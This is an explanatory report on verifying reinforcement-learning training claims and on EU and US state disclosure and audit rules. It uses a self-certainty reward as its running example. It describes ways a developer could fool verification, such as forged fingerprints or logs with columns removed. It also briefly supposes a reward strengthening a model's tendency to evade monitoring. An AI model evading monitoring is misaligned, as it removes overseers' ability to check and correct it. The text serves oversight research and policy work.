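An auditor also needs evidence that the named checkpoint processed the logged rollouts. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) provides this with a compact record of the model's activations. Every 32 tokens, the software takes the last hidden state, selects its 128 largest values and encodes them with their positions. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them less. A verifier later runs the finished text through the claimed model and compares the values, allowing for small differences.

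The method rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 values have mismatched exponents (powers of two). In tests with the same prompt and model but different processors and software, at most 28 did. Changing the prompt produced at least 67 mismatches, and using another model changed nearly all the values. The method made no errors in these experiments.

The records take 258 bytes per 32 tokens. For the 1,000-step run described earlier, with 1.8 million tokens per step, they total about 14 GB, compared with 540 TB for full probability distributions. Jaghouar and colleagues found that making the records slowed generation by about 1%. Checking them can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because a verifier can process all the tokens at once. The same pass gives the verifier the token probabilities needed to recompute a confidence reward.

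Ong and colleagues say that slight changes to a model's weights are much harder to detect. This is the main weakness of fingerprints, and it is serious for a reward that changes with every update. A fingerprint may distinguish two different models but not the checkpoints from steps 400 and 401. A cheater could also have a small model write the text and run the large one only to produce the fingerprints. Jaghouar and colleagues look for this in the probabilities that the large model gives to the chosen tokens.

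*DiFR* (2025) describes a way to check directly how the model chose its tokens. If the log includes the random seed, a verifier can repeat the sampling and see whether an honest run would have produced nearly the same text, with no added overhead for the developer. The paper also describes activation fingerprints that require 25–75% less data transfer than existing methods.

Cryptographic proofs can give stronger guarantees, but proving every calculation is still impractical. Ong and colleagues cite a system that takes 986 seconds to generate a proof for one token from a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, proving one training step with 1.8 million tokens would take about 56 years. *IMMACULATE* (2026) tests random requests and proves only how closely the results match the claimed model, because rounding differences make it infeasible to prove exact execution.

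### Replaying parts of the training

Proof-of-learning tests whether the claimed training could have produced the saved weights. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains, the developer hands over a series of checkpoints and identifies the data used between them. The verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training in them and rejects the proof if the resulting weights are too far from the recorded ones.

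Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure that distance relative to how far the weights moved during the interval:

$$\frac{\|\hat W_i-W_i\|}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat W_i-W_{i-1}\|+\|W_i-W_{i-1}\|\right)}.$$

$W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the recorded checkpoints, and $\hat W_i$ is the verifier's result. If both runs move the weights by 10 units and end 0.5 units apart, the error is 0.5/10 = 0.05. The verifier has to allow some error because of rounding, and a forger can exploit that allowance. *SciCheck* reports that later researchers found ways to create passing logs with less computation than honest training requires.

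A verifier that replays 2% of a training run needs about 2% of the run's computing power, plus suitable hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original training. It also proposes that verifiers demand a full training record for each logged snapshot of a model's weights, which would make it harder for a developer to hide an undeclared run.

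Choi and colleagues' proof-of-training-data is a stricter version that tests which data produced a model. A model fits data unusually well just after training on it, so if a checkpoint doesn't show this effect for the data that supposedly preceded it, the record is suspicious. The developer also has to derive the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one item changes the entire order.

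The new tests added 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting any replay. On a small GPT-2 model, they exposed a record that joined two separate runs and another with invented checkpoints. They missed undeclared data because the verifier didn't know what to test for, but replaying the affected interval revealed it. Small amounts of undeclared data spread over a few intervals, or slight direct changes to the weights, could still go undetected.

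Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the training data isn't known in advance. A model has to write its rollouts before it can train on them. An auditor could instead check each training step by repeating the seeded choice of questions, verifying the rollouts with fingerprints and seeds, recomputing the rewards, and replaying the weight update. Researchers have tested versions of these checks separately, but a combined check would need its own trials, especially against a developer trying to defeat it.

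Replaying an update also exposes the developer's weights and data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* notes that encryption doesn't solve this, because the verifier must decrypt the weights to use them. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. When the verifier lacks the hardware to do this, they suggest that the developer repeat a chosen interval of training and save more checkpoints, until the gaps between checkpoints are short enough for the verifier to check.

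### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps a program's data hidden from the computer's owner. It can sign a record of the program and its output with a secret key built into the chip. A developer could run the reward code in this environment, and an auditor could check the signatures without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. The overhead depends on the hardware and on how much of the training runs inside the protected part.

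The auditor must trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. That assumption is harder to defend when the developer has physical control of the machines. A signature also covers only what happened inside the protected environment. If the developer supplies altered rollouts, the chip can sign rewards that were calculated correctly from false data. The auditor would still need fingerprints and hashes of the inputs.

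### When a genuine reward favours a wrong answer

Each method supports a limited claim about the run.

| Method | What a successful check supports |
|---|---|
| Hash or Merkle root | The developer hasn't changed the record since committing to it |
| TOPLOC | The claimed model, or one very close to it, processed the text |
| Proof-of-learning | The recorded training could have produced the sampled checkpoints |
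| Proof-of-training-data | The declared data probably produced the weights, outside reinforcement learning |
| Trusted hardware | A particular program produced this output from these inputs |

All of these claims can be true even when the rewarded answers are wrong. At step 400 of the handshake run, the hashes can match, the fingerprints can identify the right model, and a recount can confirm that 15 won by five votes to three. Replaying the update can produce the recorded weights, and a trusted chip can sign every reward. The developer has then proved that training followed the reward rule, even though the rewarded answer was wrong. To find the mistake, someone still has to notice that the two people in each couple don't shake hands with each other.

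## What laws and audit schemes require developers to disclose

An auditor has to know that the reward depended on a checkpoint before they can ask for the right one. A company that trained a large model partly on the model's own confidence could disclose this in one sentence, such as "trained with reinforcement learning on self-certainty". Whether outsiders get that information depends on where the company does business and what it has promised. European law comes closest to requiring this disclosure.

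### Documentation in the European Union

The EU AI Act's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* requires providers of these models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep documents that describe the model's "training and testing process" and its evaluation results. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which cover training methods and what the model is designed to optimise for. A company that used self-certainty as a reward would therefore have to mention it. The documentation would be incomplete if it described only the training stages that used an answer key.

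A company could still give a misleading answer under this requirement. It could write that it designed the model to optimise for correct reasoning, which it hoped to reward, or that the model optimises for self-certainty, the quantity that training increased. An auditor needs both answers before disputing a score.

The public does not see the provider's documentation or the separate document given to companies that build products on the model. The provider gives the documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, only "upon request". The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the documentation as including "details of the development process". The European Union's *Annex XII* lists the contents of the companies' document, starting with a general description of the model.

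Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to meet these duties. In its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to "drawing up and keeping up-to-date model documentation". They can do this with the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The AI Office must give a legal basis and a purpose when it requests items from the form.

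The form doesn't call for much detail. In a copy published by Dastra, the field on the design of the training process begins with a request for "a general description of the main steps or stages". The recommended length for answers in the neighbouring fields on hardware and software is 100 words. A company could give a reasonable general description by listing five stages of training and mentioning self-certainty in the fourth, without supplying the formula, the code or any scores.

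Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The European Union's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* (2024) lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting a board of national representatives. But testing a finished model is a poor way to discover its reward, since different rewards can lead to nearly the same scores. The documentation is more likely to reveal the reward, and providers have a financial reason to keep that documentation accurate. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. That text came out after the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act to simplify how it applies.

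### Illinois, California and New York

Three US states have passed laws on the largest models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as built on the same template, with closely matching definitions, thresholds and requirements.

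The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers "frontier models", meaning general models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. The count includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A long training run that rewards self-certainty could therefore push a model over the threshold, but the developer still wouldn't have to tell the public what the run rewarded.

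When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that lists the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

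A confidence reward would belong in those summaries only if the developer thought it affected such a risk. For example, training on self-certainty could make a model more confident in wrong answers about drug doses. This could harm many patients, one at a time, without meeting the definition. The developer would have a much better reason to mention the reward if it noticed that the reward strengthened a tendency to evade monitoring.

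The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements, but only those about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. A company that falsely told customers it had trained a model on an answer key might not break this rule, although it might break others. From 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement that lists their addresses and, if they are privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more. The state's emergency management agency can require more information in that filing, so it could ask about rewards.

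California's and New York's laws impose similar duties and do not appear to require developers to disclose the training reward. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the usual duties under these laws and parts of the EU's AI Act as transparency reports, model cards, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports. A developer could describe its reward in any of these, but a report on catastrophic risk can be complete without it.

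In 2025, California bill SB 813 proposed private bodies that could certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed a register of AI auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (July 2026) described the Illinois audit duty as having "no analog in California or New York law", so neither bill had created a comparable duty by then.

### What an Illinois auditor would check

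From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with one section of the act. That section mainly requires the developer to write a safety framework, follow it and publish certain reports. The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. These materials could include reward code and training logs, but only if the auditor reasonably needs them to check compliance with that section.

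For example, a company might promise in its framework to test every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks before release. The auditor would ask for the tests and the release decision. If the framework doesn't cover how the company chooses rewards, the auditor could find full compliance without learning that the company used self-certainty as a reward. If the company promises to check every new reward against labelled questions, the auditor would need to know which rewards it used and see the results of the checks. How much of the training gets audited therefore depends partly on what the developer decides to promise.

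The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. It must keep the full report and any redacted information for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. This retention duty doesn't require the developer to save rollouts or checkpoints during training, so an auditor in 2028 could have a right to see materials that no longer exist.

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act. According to Latham & Watkins, the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

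### Four levels of assurance

The Illinois act leaves auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but standards for auditing AI companies are still new. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the previous one.

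| Level | Usual length | Access relevant to training | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Company statements about training; queries to several versions of a model | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs; part of the training data | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All model weights; detailed logs; authority to examine any system | Several million dollars a year |
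| 4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor can see the logits used to calculate self-certainty, so they could measure how confident a model is in its answers. But they couldn't check the reward from training step 400 without that step's rollout and checkpoint. Auditors at this level accept most of the company's statements without checking them.

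Level 2 includes samples of training logs, which could reveal a confidence reward. Suppose a company made 50 training runs and used self-certainty as a reward in one. An auditor who received the logs of ten runs chosen at random would have a 20% chance of getting that run's log. If the company chose the ten, it could leave that run out. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a Level 2 audit assumes the samples are representative and the company isn't trying to deceive anyone.

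Their list of materials that auditors might need includes checkpoint histories, training procedures and design decisions, but doesn't mention reward code. The list isn't meant to be exhaustive, and an auditor at level 2 could request the code to check a particular claim. Only from level 3 could the auditor insist on seeing it, because that level lets the auditor examine any system, process or decision. Level 3 would also give access to weights and detailed logs, if the developer had kept them.

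That level isn't available yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it might be feasible by early 2027 with enough investment, and level 4 by late 2027. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A company that met level 2 might therefore never have to show an auditor the code that calculated its rewards.

### Fraud and box-ticking

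The lower two levels can catch carelessness, such as a company that doesn't follow its own written policy, but they are less likely to catch deliberate deception. At level 2, an auditor could miss an undeclared training run. A company could hide a confidence reward with a smaller omission, by removing the column of certainty scores from otherwise genuine logs. The remaining columns might look like an ordinary run with an answer key.

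Brundage and colleagues also warn that rigid standards can turn audits into box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a favourable opinion. Auditors may also examine whatever is easiest to read instead of what matters most for risk, especially when training mixes rewards. An auditor with a week can check 500 entries in an answer key and report an error rate. The confidence term in the same reward has no entries to check, so the auditor may give it one line in the report, even if it influenced the model more.

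Illinois forbids developers to make an auditor's payment depend on the audit's results. Brundage and colleagues regard such a rule as necessary but insufficient, because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. They would prefer payment arrangements that don't leave auditors dependent on the companies they audit, and an oversight body that inspects the auditors. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without a good reason.

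### Promises and safety cases

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This could help more than an annual audit, because an evaluator who is present during a run can ask which reward it uses before anyone deletes a checkpoint. The benefit depends on the terms of access, since an evaluator who may test models but not read the training code would be in much the same position as an auditor at level 1. The White House accord that AI companies signed that month is also voluntary, so it gives outsiders no legal right to see a reward.

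In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its safety practices fit the requirements of California's law and the EU's code. The framework covers catastrophic and systemic risks from models that the company has deployed, including some used only internally. Like the state laws, it addresses a reward mainly when the reward bears on one of those risks.

Another of OpenAI's policies applies directly to rewards. After finding that some graders had seen its models' chains of thought, OpenAI wrote: "We still aim to avoid grading model CoTs during RL training." It isn't clear from this statement whether a confidence reward such as self-certainty would break the policy, since it scores the chain of thought but no grader reads the text.

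A safety case could bring such questions into the open. Feakins, Habli and Morgan define safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies the idea to training itself. A developer would then have to argue that both the training run and the resulting model are safe.

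For a run with a separate grader, part of the safety case could rest on tests of the grader. Before training, the developer could have it score 1,000 flattering answers and 1,000 candid ones, then report which kind scored higher. With self-certainty, the model being trained is also the scorer, so the developer can't test the step 400 scorer before training. The developer could instead test the starting model and promise to repeat the test every 50 steps, with a rule for stopping the run. This would be a weaker argument, but a reader could see where it was weak. Safety cases would also let auditors examine the reward sooner, because auditors at level 2 receive unredacted safety cases and verify most or all of their contents.

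### "Trained with reinforcement learning on self-certainty"

The company's one sentence would go a long way towards meeting some of these requirements, and others wouldn't call for it at all.

| Rule or scheme | Would the company have to disclose the sentence? | Who would see it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation duties | Probably, or something close to it | The AI Office, on request |
| Illinois transparency report | No, unless the reward affects a catastrophic risk | The public |
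| Illinois audit | Only if needed to check the developer's compliance | The auditor, and perhaps readers of the redacted report |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Probably not, given the shared template | – |
| Audit at level 2 | Probably, if the sampled logs include the run | The auditor |
| Voluntary promises | Only if the terms of access cover it | The evaluators |

Two companies could truthfully write the same sentence about very different training. One might have run 50 steps on 1,000 mathematics questions, checking accuracy every ten steps, and then trained with an answer key, while the other ran 5,000 steps on medical questions that nobody had labelled. Readers also couldn't tell from the sentence whether the current policy or a frozen copy calculated the score, whether the company combined it with other rewards, or whether anyone can still recompute it. Neither the sentence nor the full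 formula would show which answers became more common.

A slightly longer statement would be much more useful. Here is an invented example:

"In the third stage of training, we set each rollout's reward to its self-certainty, calculated from the current policy's probabilities. We trained for 1,000 steps on 40,000 unlabelled mathematics and medical questions, using self-certainty as a stand-in for correctness and no other reward. On 400 labelled questions kept out of training, accuracy rose from 61% to 68% by step 700, then fell to 64%. We released the step-700 model and have kept every fiftieth checkpoint."

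This is short enough for a field on the EU's form, and it covers several of the questions in a Reward Report. An overseer would learn that the reward stopped tracking accuracy after step 700, and that labels influenced the finished model because the company used them to choose when to stop training. They could also ask how many of the 400 labelled questions were medical. To check any of the scores, they would still need the kind of log proposed earlier.

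### The developers' side

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A competitor would learn from the invented statement that 1,000 steps of self-certainty were too many and about 700 were right, which the developer might have needed months of experiments to find out. The choice of questions could be even more useful to a competitor. The X Radio reports that lawmakers amended the Illinois bill after Anthropic and others raised concerns, and that the changes included protocols for protecting proprietary information.

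The act lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. A company could redact the number of steps and the source of the questions and still disclose that it used self-certainty. It could also try to redact the whole statement. The public would then learn only that the company had withheld something about its training method, and would have to trust that the auditor had read it.

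The security of the weights is a more serious objection. Each checkpoint is a working copy of the model, so each one a company keeps is another file worth stealing. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. They propose that auditors examine the files on company devices or in closed rooms on the company's premises. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets a company and an auditor run an evaluation without revealing their secrets to each other, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

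Illinois allows similar precautions, including limits on taking notes and copying materials. These protect the weights, but they make it harder for anyone to check the auditor. An auditor who finds that a logged score doesn't match the checkpoint may be unable to take the score, the rollout or any notes off the premises. A second auditor may then have to repeat the work there, and the company would need to keep the files until that happens.

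Audits are also expensive, though less of a burden for the companies these laws cover. The smallest developer that Illinois would require to hire an auditor has $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million audit would cost it 0.2% of revenue. Storing the checkpoints of a very large model can add to the cost. The shortage of qualified auditors may be harder to solve than the cost.

These objections are much weaker against a short written statement of the reward, which an engineer can write in a few hours and the developer can give to a regulator in confidence. A law could require that statement for every stage of training, and require developers to keep checkpoints only for stages whose rewards nobody can recompute without them. A developer that trained only with an answer key would have very little to keep.
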